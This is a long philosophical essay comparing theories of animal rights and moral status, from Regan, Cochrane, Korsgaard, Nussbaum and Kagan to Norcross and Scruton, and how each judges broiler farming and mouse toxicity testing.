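Regan begins with a murder that he thinks utilitarians would have to approve. His imaginary Aunt Bea is old and sour but healthy and wants to go on living. If he kills her now, with the help of a crooked doctor, he gets her money early and can give a large sum to a children's hospital. Nobody finds out, and the children's joy exceeds what she has lost. A utilitarian reply that real murders seldom go so smoothly would not explain why this one would be wrong. Regan thinks the mistake is to value only the satisfactions in a person's life, as one might value the drink in a cup but not the cup.

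He proposes that Aunt Bea has "inherent value", which she keeps however unhappy or useless she is. All individuals with inherent value have it equally, and they have a right to respectful treatment, so nobody may treat them as resources for others. He calls this rule the respect principle.

Regan argues that all the humans who plainly have inherent value have it because they are "subjects of a life". A subject of a life wants, believes, remembers and expects things, and its life goes well or badly for it whatever its use to anyone else. Reason can't be the basis of inherent value, because some of these humans cannot reason. Pigs and rats are also subjects of a life, so Regan concludes that they have the same inherent value as people.

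Regan holds that all animals with inherent value have it equally, even though the memory and foresight that qualify them come in degrees. This is consistent, just as every adult can have one vote although people mature at different rates. But the view needs a threshold, and Regan set it at mentally normal mammals aged a year or more. Broiler chickens are birds and die at six weeks, and most laboratory mice die before they are a year old, so neither clearly meets it.

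Regan chose the line because hardly anyone would dispute that the animals above it qualify, and he never claimed that those below it lack rights. By 2004 he thought there was abundant reason to include birds, and that fish might qualify. In a comment on his preface, the philosopher Evelyn Pluhar adds that he always gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. With the benefit of the doubt, his theory covers the chickens and the mice, though a critic can fairly ask for evidence that a six-week-old chick can expect things as well as feel pain.

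Regan rejects both practices outright. He thinks the basic wrong of the farm is treating the birds as a renewable resource. Their pain makes it worse, but larger sheds and slower-growing breeds would not fix the basic wrong. On research he writes, "Lab animals are not our tasters; we are not their kings." Without the mouse test, some patients would wait longer for a safe drug or never get one. On his view, they have no more claim to the benefits of the test than a children's hospital has to money obtained by killing Aunt Bea.

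Other defenders of rights are less strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals notes that violating a right may be justified in dire enough circumstances. The violation is still a wrong, and it creates a duty to compensate the victim or to prevent such conflicts from arising again.

### The dog in the lifeboat

Four adult humans and a dog are in a lifeboat that can carry only four. If all five stay aboard, they will all die. In a 1985 exchange with Singer in The New York Review of Books, Regan said that it would not be wrong to throw the dog, or even a million dogs, overboard to save the humans.

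Abbate explains Regan's reasoning in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*. Death takes away an individual's remaining opportunities for satisfaction, and Regan thinks a human normally has more of these to lose than a dog. He also holds that if one individual would end up worse off than any of the others, that individual's claim comes first, however many others there are. He compares losses one individual at a time and never adds them together. By the same rule, it would not be wrong to throw a million humans overboard to save one dog if each of them had less to lose than the dog.

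Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, argues that Regan abandons his own principles when he accepts sacrificing the dog, and that he is right to abandon them because subjects of a life are not all equal in worth. But individuals of equal worth can have different amounts to lose. A doctor can treat a patient about to lose a leg before one about to lose a toe without thinking that the second patient matters less.

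Regan's way of measuring the losses is harder to defend. In 2004 he said that the highest satisfaction comes from thinking impartially about moral choices, which dogs cannot do. Abbate objects that this ranks human lives too. People would count as having less to lose if they find meaning in caring for particular others, or if poverty and oppression have denied them the highest satisfaction. She would stop comparing the value of lives altogether. That avoids the insulting ranking but also removes Regan's reason for sacrificing the dog.

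Another problem is Regan's claim that we should sacrifice even a million dogs to save one human. Daniel Kary suggested that the human should survive because a human's possible experiences have greater value, a solution that *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) opposes. If we could add such values together, enough dogs would presumably outweigh the human. But Regan's refusal to add up harms to different individuals leads to strange results even when no animals are involved, since he would have to let a million people each lose a leg to save one person's life.

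Singer accused Regan of inconsistency for allowing people to sacrifice a dog in a lifeboat but not in a laboratory. Regan replied that the dog in the boat already runs the same risk as everyone else, whereas experimenters force animals to run risks for the sake of others. Singer then imagined a deadly virus that infects both dogs and humans, and scientists who can save some of the sick only through experiments that kill others. Since nobody forced these dogs into danger, he argued, Regan should allow experiments on them. And since Regan doesn't weigh the number of individuals harmed, he should prefer experimenting on a million dogs to experimenting on one human. Singer concluded that Regan's view, which was supposed to abolish animal experiments, would permit more of them than utilitarianism does.

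In 2004 Regan answered that people wrong a dog as soon as they bring it into a laboratory to use it. Gayle Dean-Bass, a reader of his preface, pointed out that the dog might be there for another reason, and imagined researchers and a colleague's pet catching the same unknown disease. Singer, following the philosopher Dale Jamieson, also doubted that the dog's history matters so much, because someone pulling a drowning animal into a boat should not first have to ask whether it fell or someone pushed it.

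Regan could give a better answer by using a distinction that the American philosopher Warren Quinn drew in 1989. The people in the lifeboat need the dog's place, and they would be just as safe if it had never come aboard. The scientists benefit from having the dog, because they need its body to learn anything, so they are using it as a resource, which the respect principle forbids. On this reading, Regan can consistently throw the dog overboard and refuse to experiment on it.

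His verdict on the farm and the mouse test doesn't depend on this dispute, because breeders produce healthy mice for the test and the chickens share no emergency with the people who eat them. A critic who wants to allow the test has to weaken the animals' rights. Warren does this in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position* by giving rights to all sentient animals but letting people override most of those rights for reasons that wouldn't justify overriding a person's.

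### Cochrane's rights without liberation

The British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane bases rights on interests, so his argument doesn't depend on inherent value. In *Animal Rights and Animal Experiments*, Cochrane (2007) adopts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition that someone has a right if, other things being equal, one of their interests is a sufficient reason to put other people under a duty. For each right that animals might have, Cochrane therefore looks for an interest strong enough to support it.

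An animal's interest in not suffering is strong enough to ground a right. A person with a broken leg may worry about the future in a way that a dog with the same injury does not, but the person also knows that the pain will end. Cochrane thinks that which of them suffers more depends on the circumstances, and that suffering is a serious harm to both.

Cochrane thinks an animal's interest in staying alive is weaker than a person's. Someone looking forward to next weekend has memories, plans and desires that link them closely to the person who will enjoy it. A mouse has far fewer links to its future self, so it has less of a stake in what that self would enjoy. Cochrane still concludes that researchers may not kill mice, even painlessly and to find treatments for people. Newborn babies also have few such links, and he thinks both babies and mice have a right not to be killed in experiments.

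*Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (Cochrane, 2009) argues that liberty matters to people even when they are happy without it. The man in *The Truman Show*, for example, lives happily without knowing that his life is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Liberty still matters to him because people can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Most animals cannot, so a lack of liberty need not in itself harm them. Raising a child solely to be a gymnast harms the child even if the training is pleasant, but training a horse to jump need not harm the horse. Great apes and dolphins may be exceptions, so Cochrane would ban keeping and using them as a precaution.

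For Cochrane, animals therefore have a right not to be made to suffer and a right not to be killed, but usually no right against being kept, owned or used. The broiler farm violates both rights, and so does the toxicity test, which makes some mice ill and kills them all. But he would allow a painless experiment that left the mice alive and well.

Cochrane treats babies differently in his arguments about death and liberty. To argue that mice should be protected from death, he starts from the belief that babies have a right to life. On liberty, he starts from animals and accepts that babies have no right against harmless use either. He softens this by noting that their parents would have to agree, and that parents already dress babies up and hold ceremonies for them without benefiting them. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation by Alasdair Cochrane*, a review of the 2012 book in which Cochrane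 developed the theory, Ebert (2015) argues that he accepts this conclusion too quickly. Exhibiting well-fed infants in a human zoo would cause an outcry. If it would also wrong the infants, then a being that isn't autonomous can have a right against more than pain and death.

Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, argues that freedom matters for animals even if it is only a means to other goods. If two people want to teach, but only one of them could also become a lawyer or an accountant, that person is better placed because people's wishes change unpredictably. Similarly, a farmer can't list in advance everything a pig will want, so giving it space and choices may work better than trying to supply each good directly. This supports giving animals much more freedom, but Schmidt doesn't think it rules out all use of them. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* goes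 further, arguing that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty that deserves protection by a right to be free.

### Korsgaard's two kinds of end

Kant thought only rational beings are ends in themselves. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard argues that this phrase has two senses. In the active sense, an end in itself is a being that can make moral laws and hold others to them, which only rational beings can do. In the passive sense, it is a being whose good is worth protecting for its own sake. Korsgaard thinks animals are ends in this passive sense, and she infers this from what people do whenever they pursue their own good.

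1. When I look for relief from toothache, I treat the relief as worth having, and I expect others not to stand in my way without a reason.
2. I make this claim simply because I am a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
3. Consistency therefore requires me to treat the good of every such creature as worth protecting.
4. Animals are such creatures.

The argument is most vulnerable at step 2. An egoist could say that relief from my toothache is worth having only for me. Korsgaard can answer that people with a toothache think that someone blocking the door to the dentist has a reason to move. But a traditional Kantian could accept this and say that my claim binds others because I am a rational being who has chosen to pursue the relief. Step 3 would then extend only to other rational beings.

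Korsgaard replies that much of what people ask others to respect has nothing to do with reason. In a 2007 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she writes that the desire to avoid pain comes from "our animal nature, not from our rational nature". This shows what people's claims are about, but not what gives people the standing to make them. Citizens and tourists both need clean water, for example, but only citizens can vote for it. Babies are a harder case for the Kantian, because a baby's toothache surely gives others a reason to help even though the baby can't yet choose anything rationally. Korsgaard's conclusion is therefore more convincing than her claim that anyone who values their own good is already committed to it.

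Korsgaard also denies that gains and losses to different creatures add up to a total, because she thinks whatever is good is good for someone. If a test harms 100 mice and helps 1,000 patients, it is bad for each mouse and good for each patient, but there is nobody for whom the whole outcome is better. She opposes killing animals for food, and both the farm and the mouse test treat animals in ways incompatible with their own good. Keeping animals can be acceptable. Korsgaard has suggested asking what an animal could plausibly agree to if it were able to. A sheep might accept shearing in return for food and protection, but not slaughter.

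### Nussbaum on thwarted striving

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that people do an animal an injustice when they wrongfully thwart its striving to live its own kind of life, whether through cruelty or neglect. Her theory covers only sentient animals, because a plant's growth isn't striving in her sense.

She describes what animals need as a list of capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or enjoy something important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list in her 2006 book includes life, health, bodily integrity, use of the senses, emotions, company, play and some control over one's surroundings. Each animal is entitled to a reasonable minimum of each capability, in the form that suits its species. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another, so plentiful food doesn't compensate a broiler for legs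 that can't carry it. A chicken engineered to feel no pain would still lack most of these capabilities if it spent its life in a packed shed.

Nussbaum's view of the mouse test is less absolute than Regan's. She regards valuable medical experiments as tragic conflicts, in which people may for now have to wrong animals. She holds that they must limit the harm and develop other methods, so that future researchers don't face the same choice.

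Nussbaum's list depends on knowing what counts as flourishing for each species, and Cochrane argues that this confuses being a good specimen with having a good life. A stag that fights its rivals behaves as stags do, but the loser may die slowly of its wounds. Hunting may be natural for humans, but a person who never hunts can live well. Nussbaum can answer that she selects the activities that matter rather than copying her standards from nature. But then the species norm no longer settles what is good for a stag, and she needs another reason for leaving fighting off her list.

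Predators make the problem worse, because a tiger exercises one of its central abilities by ending a gazelle's life. In 2006 Nussbaum mentioned a zoo that gave its tiger a large ball on a rope to attack instead. That might satisfy a captive tiger, but nobody can feed and entertain all the wild ones. She accepts that people cannot yet stop predation without causing worse harm, but she doesn't think predation is good for the gazelle just because it is natural. Cochrane similarly would help wild animals where compelling evidence shows that this reduces harm overall, and he warns that removing predators could let some prey species multiply and crowd out others.

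### Citizens, sovereign communities and residents

All these theories base animals' claims on what the animals are like. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian writers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka add claims based on an animal's relationship with people. They argue that every sentient animal has basic rights against killing, torture, confinement and enslavement, and that its other rights depend on which of three groups it belongs to.

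- **Domesticated animals** should be citizens, because people brought them into human society and made them dependent. They are owed medical care, protection, access to public spaces and a say in political decisions that affect them.
- **Wild animals** should have sovereignty over the places where they live. People may not invade these territories or take over the management of the animals' lives.
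- **Animals that live among people without being domesticated**, such as squirrels and raccoons, should be "denizens". They have a secure right to stay, and planners must consider them, but nobody has to protect them from predators.

A laboratory mouse is domesticated and so would be a citizen, a house mouse is a denizen, and a mouse in a remote forest belongs to a sovereign community. None of them may be used in toxicity tests, but only the laboratory mouse is entitled to veterinary care. Broiler chickens would also be citizens, so farms violate their basic rights and deny them the care owed to members of a society.

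*Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* reports the objection that animals can't belong to a political community with humans because they lack the autonomy that civic participation requires. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that many people with severe cognitive disabilities are citizens, and that they take part through others who know them well and can tell what they want.

Relying on human interpreters answers the objection that citizens must be able to argue and vote, but it doesn't ensure that the interpreters are honest or right. A farmer who knows the hens best may also want their eggs, and a dog may try to please an owner who beats it. The rights Cochrane proposes are easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a hen is lame without working out what it would want from a political decision.

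Sovereignty has a different weakness. Human communities deserve self-government partly because it can protect their members, but no community of herring protects its young, most of which die soon after hatching. Sovereignty would stop trawlers from taking the adults and developers from destroying their spawning grounds, but it would not help the young fish that starve. Someone who accepts Cochrane's view could agree that people should usually leave wild animals alone, but only because intervening often makes things worse.

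### Painless killing and keeping animals

The broiler farm is wrong under all five theories, and Singer condemns it too. He told Regan in 1985 that their philosophical differences hardly mattered in a society that still treated animals as tools and food. The theories differ more on practices that cause little or no suffering.

| Theory | The mouse test | Painless killing for food | Keeping animals |
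|---|---|---|---|
| Regan | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if people keep them as resources |
| Cochrane | Wrong, because it hurts and kills | Wrong unless needed for survival | Allowed for most species if they don't suffer |
| Korsgaard | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed if it is compatible with their good |
| Nussbaum | A wrong that may be unavoidable for now | Wrong for animals whose plans it cuts short | Allowed if they can flourish |
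| Donaldson and Kymlicka | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed if they live as fellow citizens |

These theories mostly avoid the replaceability argument, that a new happy hen makes up for the loss of one killed painlessly. If the claim belongs to the first hen, giving another a good life doesn't satisfy it. Nussbaum allows the largest exception. She thinks death harms an animal by interrupting activities that extend over time, so a painless death might not harm a creature that lives entirely in the present. Some fish may be like this, though few of the fish people eat die painlessly.

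The theories disagree more sharply about keeping animals. Francione, who wants to abolish the ownership of animals, would stop breeding domesticated animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka object that this responds to a history of injustice by getting rid of its victims. They would let people use some of what animals produce, such as wool or eggs, if this didn't interfere with the animals' lives, but they worry that selling these products would bring back the pressure to exploit the animals. Regan rejects all commercial animal farming. Cochrane doesn't object to a business owning hens as long as it doesn't hurt or kill them.

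Even Cochrane's rules would make eggs expensive. Suppose a healthy hen lives eight years but lays well for only three, and the farmer must also keep her brother, whom a hatchery would normally kill on his first day. The farm then has to feed and house two birds for eight years each to get three good years of eggs.

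## Can ordinary practice be defended if humans matter more than animals?

Most people who defend farming and animal experiments accept neither equal consideration nor animal rights. They grant that animals have minds but hold that animals matter less than people. On this view, seriously harming an animal still needs a reason, as claim 2 requires, but the reason can be weaker than the one needed to harm a person. Whether ordinary practice is permissible depends on how much less animals matter and what people gain from the harm.

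### Nozick's two-part morality

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick first argues that animals count for something. He imagines someone who wants to snap their fingers to music but knows that, by a strange causal connection, this will kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. He expects readers to agree that snapping would be wrong.

He then considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice an animal only if the total benefit to humans and other animals outweighs the loss. They may not sacrifice a human to benefit others at all, or only under far stricter conditions. The position is attractive because we might expect some beings to deserve more protection than a stone and less than a person. Many people's judgements in psychological experiments roughly fit this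 position.

The position supports farming less than it seems to. It gives an animal's suffering the same weight that ordinary utilitarianism gives a person's, and humans get extra protection only from the ban on sacrificing them. Eating beans instead of chicken doesn't sacrifice anyone, so the ban doesn't apply, and the position permits a broiler farm only if the farm's benefits exceed the birds' suffering.

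Nozick thought the benefits of eating meat were too small to justify killing animals. He imagines someone who loves swinging a baseball bat but can only do it where a cow is standing, so each swing would smash a cow's skull. The batter takes no pleasure in hurting the cow, and another exercise would be only slightly less fun. Nozick asks what principle could forbid the swing and still let people kill animals for the extra pleasure of eating them. He concludes that Americans should not eat meat, and Milburn (2017) reports in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* that Nozick was a vegetarian.

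Nozick also had doubts about the two-part position. It protects people too strictly, since it forbids causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from terrible suffering. It might even rule out punishing people for cruelty. It protects animals too weakly, because if people always gained more from using an animal than the animal lost, they could sacrifice animals almost without limit. It also doesn't clearly forbid killing animals painlessly or breeding them to be contented slaves. Milburn warns against treating the slogan as Nozick's considered view, because Nozick called it "too minimal" when he introduced it.

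Nozick later suggested, in a 1983 review of Regan's book, that members of any species may give each other extra weight, an idea close to Williams's defence of loyalty to humans. According to Milburn, Nozick recognised that his arguments for this were weak. He still held in that review that animals have inherent value, though less than people have.

### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan (2019), in *How to count animals, more or less*, gives a fuller account of why animals might matter less. He calls his view "hierarchy" and its rival, equal consideration, "unitarianism". His overview of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, argues that the mental capacities that make a being matter come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should matter more unless something prevents it. On this view, people have a higher status than dogs, and dogs have a higher status than fish.

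Unitarians already put a person before an animal when the person has more to lose. Hierarchists go further and give the person priority even when the stakes are equal. Suppose a pig has half a person's status, and both have toothaches of equal intensity and duration. A simple version of hierarchy multiplies the harm by the victim's status, so the pig's toothache matters half as much as the person's.

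*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) describes one of Kagan's main arguments, which concerns fairness. Many people think that those who are worse off have a stronger claim to help. Even a flourishing mouse probably has far less welfare than most humans do. If mice had the same status as people, humans would have to devote nearly all their efforts to improving animals' lives. Kagan finds this unacceptable and concludes that animals' claims must be weaker.

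Brouwer and van der Deijl think a unitarian can resist this argument. A duty to help the world's poorest people could also take over a rich person's life, and nobody concludes from this that the poor have a lower moral status. The unitarian could instead say that morality limits how much anyone has to give up for others.

Kagan also appeals to intuition. He is inclined to think that if a person and an animal both need help and have equal welfare at stake, it is better to help the person. But it is hard to see why the ability to plan a career should make a person's toothache matter more than an animal's equally painful one. That ability explains why a person loses more by dying or going to prison, and unitarians already count those losses. The intuition may also come partly from growing up in a society that ranks humans first.

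The case for hierarchy is stronger for people who believe in rights. In one of Kagan's examples, Tom is stranded on a desert island and can survive only by killing fish. If a fish's right to life were as strong as a person's, Tom would apparently have to starve. On a hierarchical view, the fish has a weaker right, which Tom's need can override.

The obvious worry about hierarchy is that it also ranks humans. Adults differ in their mental capacities, so some would have a slightly higher status than others. Kagan himself is fairly relaxed about this, because the differences are tiny compared with the gap between a person and a fly. For those who aren't, he suggests that moral rules have to suit people as they are. People cannot reliably place one another on a fine scale, so the best rules would recognise only about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one. He illustrates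 the idea with a tentative list:

- persons
- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

Even this rough list is awkward for ordinary farming, because it puts pigs on the same level as dogs.

It also makes human equality depend on people being bad at measuring minds. If someone invented a cheap and accurate test of the relevant capacities, the case for giving all humans the same status would be weaker. Kagan accepts that some very severely impaired people may have a lower status than other humans, though he thinks the best rules might limit this to the most extreme cases. Many readers will find even that limited exception unacceptable.

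Kagan still doesn't defend ordinary practice. He calls the way people treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He admits that his book doesn't fully argue for that verdict, which would need a more complete theory, but a rough calculation makes it plausible.

### How steep a discount does a chicken dinner need?

The earlier calculation, using the middle welfare range, equated the harm from one serving of chicken with the loss of about 600 minutes of healthy human life. It assumed the bird is on average a quarter of the way from neutral to the worst it can feel, and it already allowed for the possibility that chickens feel less intensely than people. A status discount would reduce the figure further by giving less weight to equally intense suffering.

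The benefits also need a value in minutes. Compare the chicken with the best plant-based meal the eater could have had instead:

- **Ordinary pleasure:** for half an hour, the chicken makes the eater better off by a tenth of the distance from neutral to the best a person can feel. This is worth 3 minutes.
- **A rare treat:** the improvement is half of that distance, which is worth 15 minutes.
- **A saving of $2:** if a healthy year is worth $580,000, this buys about 1.8 minutes.

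The table shows the greatest weight that the chicken's suffering could have, relative to equally bad human suffering, without outweighing the benefit.

| Benefit | Low estimate (harm of 3.6 minutes) | Middle estimate (600 minutes) | High estimate (1,560 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pleasure | 5/6 | 1/200 | 1/520 |
| Rare treat | no discount needed | 1/40 | 1/100 |
| $2 saving | 1/2 | 1/330 | 1/860 |

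At the low estimate, the meal is almost justified even without discounting the chicken's suffering, so someone who thinks that chickens barely feel anything doesn't need Kagan's theory. At the middle estimate, the ordinary meal is justified only if a chicken's suffering counts for less than 1/200 as much as a person's. That limit rises to 1/80 if the bird is on average only a tenth of the way to the worst it can feel. If its life is good overall, the main issue is whether people may kill it.

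Counting chickens for a 200th as much as people, or less, would excuse the dinner, but it would also excuse a kind of cruelty that almost everyone condemns. Suppose a boy tortures a hen for five minutes, and she feels as bad as a hen can. At the middle estimate and a weight of 1/200, her agony matters as much as half a second of human life. If the boy enjoys himself even slightly, the benefit is greater than the harm.

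A defender can reply that torture is wrong because enjoying another being's pain is vicious, regardless of the total pleasure and pain. This doesn't explain why it is wrong for Nozick's batter to smash cows' skulls in order to swing a bat, since the batter takes no pleasure in their deaths.

### Fred's puppies

In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) develops a similar case in more detail. Fred loses the ability to enjoy chocolate after a car accident. The only remedy is "cocoamone", a fictional hormone that puppies' brains produce after long and severe suffering. Fred keeps 26 puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers each one at 26 weeks. One puppy gives him enough cocoamone for a week. He isn't a sadist, and he would gladly use another method if there were one.

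Everyone condemns Fred, and Norcross argues that people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat do the same kind of thing, because they also support severe suffering for the sake of taste. He considers six possible differences between Fred and these buyers.

| Proposed difference | Norcross's answer |
|---|---|
| Fred hurts the animals himself. | He would be no better if he paid someone else to do it. |
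| Many shoppers don't know how farm animals live. | The argument then applies only to shoppers who know at least part of the truth. |
| One shopper cannot change a huge industry. | A decent person would still refuse cocoamone from a huge industry, and a small chance of preventing enormous harm matters. |
| Fred needs the suffering, while on farms it is a side effect. | Even a side effect needs a large enough benefit to justify it, and Fred would be no better if the suffering were only a side effect of his method. |
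| Puppies are cleverer or more loyal. | This is doubtful for pigs, and Fred could not excuse himself by choosing stupid, disloyal puppies. |
| People care more about puppies. | This is a fact about people's feelings, and Fred would be no better in a country where people ate dogs. |

To support his answer about huge industries, Norcross imagines a restaurant in Alabama that serves chocolate mousse with coffee containing cocoamone, a chemical obtained by torturing puppies. The industry is too large for one diner to save any puppies by abstaining, but he thinks a decent person who knew where the cocoamone came from would still refuse a second helping. If he is right, people can have a reason not to take part in a wrong even when they cannot reduce it. That reason would apply to meat even if the averaging argument about individual purchases failed.

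The comparison does exaggerate how much harm a chicken eater causes. Norcross assumes that an American chicken eater eats 25 chickens a year. Each chicken lives for about six weeks, so this keeps roughly three alive in sheds at any one time. Fred keeps 26 puppies and probably treats them worse. But few people would excuse him if he kept only three puppies and treated them as farms treat chickens.

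Nozick had already noted that such comparisons expose a conflict between two judgements without showing which one to change. A reader could decide that Fred did nothing wrong, but hardly anyone will, so the comparison puts much more pressure on the judgement about meat. It doesn't count against a farm that gives its animals good lives, because such a farm doesn't treat its animals as Fred does.

### Do common beliefs already condemn the practice?

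In *The Commonsense Case for Ethical Vegetarianism*, Engel (2016) tries to reach a broader conclusion without a theory of how much animals count. He imagines adopting a puppy called Mocha, castrating him without an anaesthetic, and shutting him in a crate too small to turn round in. Three months later, he slaughters Mocha while the dog is fully conscious. His plan to eat Mocha doesn't excuse any of this, and neither would doing it for "Carni", a paying customer too squeamish to do it herself.

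1. It is wrong to harm, abuse or kill a sentient animal, or make it suffer, for no good reason.
2. It is wrong to pay someone else to do so.
3. All meat farming harms and kills animals, and there is no good reason for this where equally nutritious plant foods are available.
4. People who buy meat pay farmers and slaughterhouses to do it.
5. So it is wrong to buy meat where such plant foods are available.

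The first two premises don't involve equality or rights, so someone who ranks humans far above animals can accept them. Engel quotes Cohen, who defended animal research but agreed that people should not hurt or kill animals without justification.

The argument therefore depends on what counts as a good reason. Engel holds that a good reason must outweigh the animal's most important interests. Someone who likes the smell of burning puppies has a reason to burn them, but not a good one, and he thinks the taste of meat is no better a reason. He adds that beans and grains are cheap, and that North American dietitians' associations consider well-planned vegetarian and vegan diets adequate at every stage of life. He also claims that plant-based diets are healthier, but many of the studies he cites compare people who chose their own diets and may differ in other ways. He needs only the weaker claim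 that such diets are adequate.

A supporter of hierarchy could accept Engel's first premise and say that a reason is good enough if it outweighs the animal's discounted interests. For ordinary chicken, the middle estimate still supports Engel's conclusion unless the discount is very steep. Where suffering is concerned, then, common beliefs seem to imply that most of what farms do is wrong.

Common beliefs are less clear about painless killing. Many people agree with Bentham that eating an animal is a good enough reason to kill it quickly. Engel objects by appealing to the belief that killing a sentient animal is worse than killing a plant, other things being equal. For example, if an experiment would work equally well on a dog or a plant, researchers should use the plant. But other things aren't equal at dinner for someone who enjoys beef much more than beans. The two sides disagree about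 whether that extra enjoyment can justify a painless death, and common sense doesn't settle it.

### Good husbandry

The English philosopher Roger Scruton (1996) opposed animal rights. He argued that only beings who can take on duties have rights, but that people who keep animals acquire a duty of care to them. He held that a farmer owes livestock food, shelter, company, a life that suits their nature and a quick death. If farmers met these duties, Scruton thought, people could eat meat in good conscience. He also warned that hasty laws could leave animals worse off and antagonise the people who look after them.

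This is probably the best defence of eating meat, because it gives weight to both the animals and the farmer's work. It fits the common belief that people owe more to animals in their care than to wild ones. It also implies that cruelty is wrong even when it is profitable. Someone who thinks killing a healthy animal wrongs it will still object, but the defence doesn't have to excuse any serious suffering.

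Scruton's defence would permit few existing farms, though, and would condemn the kind that supply most of the world's meat. Scruton himself condemned the close confinement of pigs. *Review of Animal Liberation Now* argues that meat cannot be both cheap and humane at current levels of demand, so it would have to become a luxury.

### Need, livelihoods and culture

Some people cannot live on plants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people in the Arctic, nomadic peoples and poor rural communities. Engel excludes people who lack edible plants, and someone who ranks humans above animals can easily defend them, since survival is about as strong a reason as anyone could have. The same reasoning may cover a person whose illness makes a plant-based diet unsafe. It doesn't extend to everyone in the same country, because it depends on the alternatives each person has.

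Livelihoods also matter, and a farmer who has borrowed heavily to build a broiler shed may find it hard to stop. But in Norcross's story, cocoamone production is Alabama's leading industry, and nobody would think the jobs justified torturing the puppies. Jobs are a better reason to give workers time and money to change than to continue a harmful practice indefinitely. When South Korea's parliament voted in 2024 to end the dog-meat trade, it gave farmers and traders a three-year grace period.

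Food is part of many festivals, family memories and religious practices, so people who give up a traditional dish can lose more than its taste. The calculation for one chicken dinner did not include this loss. A meal that brings a family together once a year may be worth much more than 15 minutes, and it accounts for only a small part of the meat the family eats. This could justify an occasional dish, but it does little to justify everyday meals such as a chicken sandwich at a desk.

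Critics of other cultures' food are often inconsistent. Norcross recalls that before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers protested to South Korea about its treatment of dogs and cats, but not about English factory farms. The players can fairly be criticized for this inconsistency, but it doesn't justify either practice. If tradition were enough to justify dog meat in Korea, it would also have justified bear-baiting in Tudor England.

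### Medical benefit

Ranking humans above animals justifies medical research more easily than farming. Research can save a person's life or relieve a serious illness, so an experiment may be justified even if animals' interests are discounted only modestly or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a utilitarian view on which crucial interests always override trivial ones. It forbids harming animals to test another cosmetic, but sometimes permits harming a few animals in an experiment that is very likely to help many people with a serious disease.

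The same view might allow an equally promising experiment on one unwilling human, who would be a better model of human disease. Nozick's two-part morality and Kagan's hierarchy can both avoid this by giving people stronger protection, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to permit some research on mice but none on unwilling people. But this reasoning supports only experiments with a good chance of an important benefit, and the average animal test of a new therapy is a weak guide to whether patients will benefit.

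### Views that do without a ranking

Some philosophers think we shouldn't start by asking how much an animal counts. Rosalind Hursthouse, who works on virtue ethics, asks instead what a compassionate and temperate person would do. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes coming to see some of her attitudes to meat as "greedy, self-indulgent, childish". She noticed that she loved television programmes about animals' lives and also enjoyed eating animals. She changed because she had come to see animals as having lives of their own, without deciding that they had rights. Her approach can explain why a decent person would refuse food produced by cruelty, such as the second mousse, even if refusing saved no animals.

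The American philosopher Cora Diamond pointed out in a 1978 essay that people don't eat their dead, even after an accident that leaves the flesh fit to eat. This is because people don't see one another as food, not because of the dead person's interests. Diamond thinks someone can come to see animals in a similar way, as fellow creatures who share a mortal life with us. Engel's argument allows people to eat an animal accidentally killed by a car, but Diamond's view can explain why some vegetarians would still refuse.

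Feminist philosophers developed care ethics, which gives a central place to sympathy and relationships. Elizabeth Anderson argues that whether a being matters morally depends deeply on the relations it can have with people, as well as on its own capacities. Lori Gruen recommends "entangled empathy", which combines feeling with careful thought about the animal's point of view. Someone applying it to a sow in a crate would ask what a sow wants, such as room to root and build a nest, instead of imagining a human in the same crate. They would also ask why she is kept there, and the reasons include the price of pork.

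These views give little guidance to people who don't share the perception. A kind farmer may know a pig well, feel affection for it and still see it as an animal to raise for food. Scruton also appealed to virtue and sympathy, yet concluded that people may eat meat. If Hursthouse and a conscientious farmer both think they see the pig as a compassionate person would, an appeal to compassion cannot settle which of them is right. Norcross's point about puppies applies here too, since responding differently to two animals doesn't show that they deserve different treatment.

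A defender can reply that other arguments also rely on shared perceptions. The story of Fred persuades people only because they already find his basement horrifying. Perceptions can also improve. A shopper who pictures a farmyard may feel differently after visiting a broiler shed, and someone who must avoid such a visit to keep enjoying chicken has reason to suspect that their attitude depends on not seeing how chickens live. But two people may know how pigs live and still see them differently. To persuade the other, one would have to point to something about the pig, such as its pain, and explain why it matters enough to stop eating pork. They would then be arguing about how much the pig's pain counts, which is the question these views were meant to avoid.
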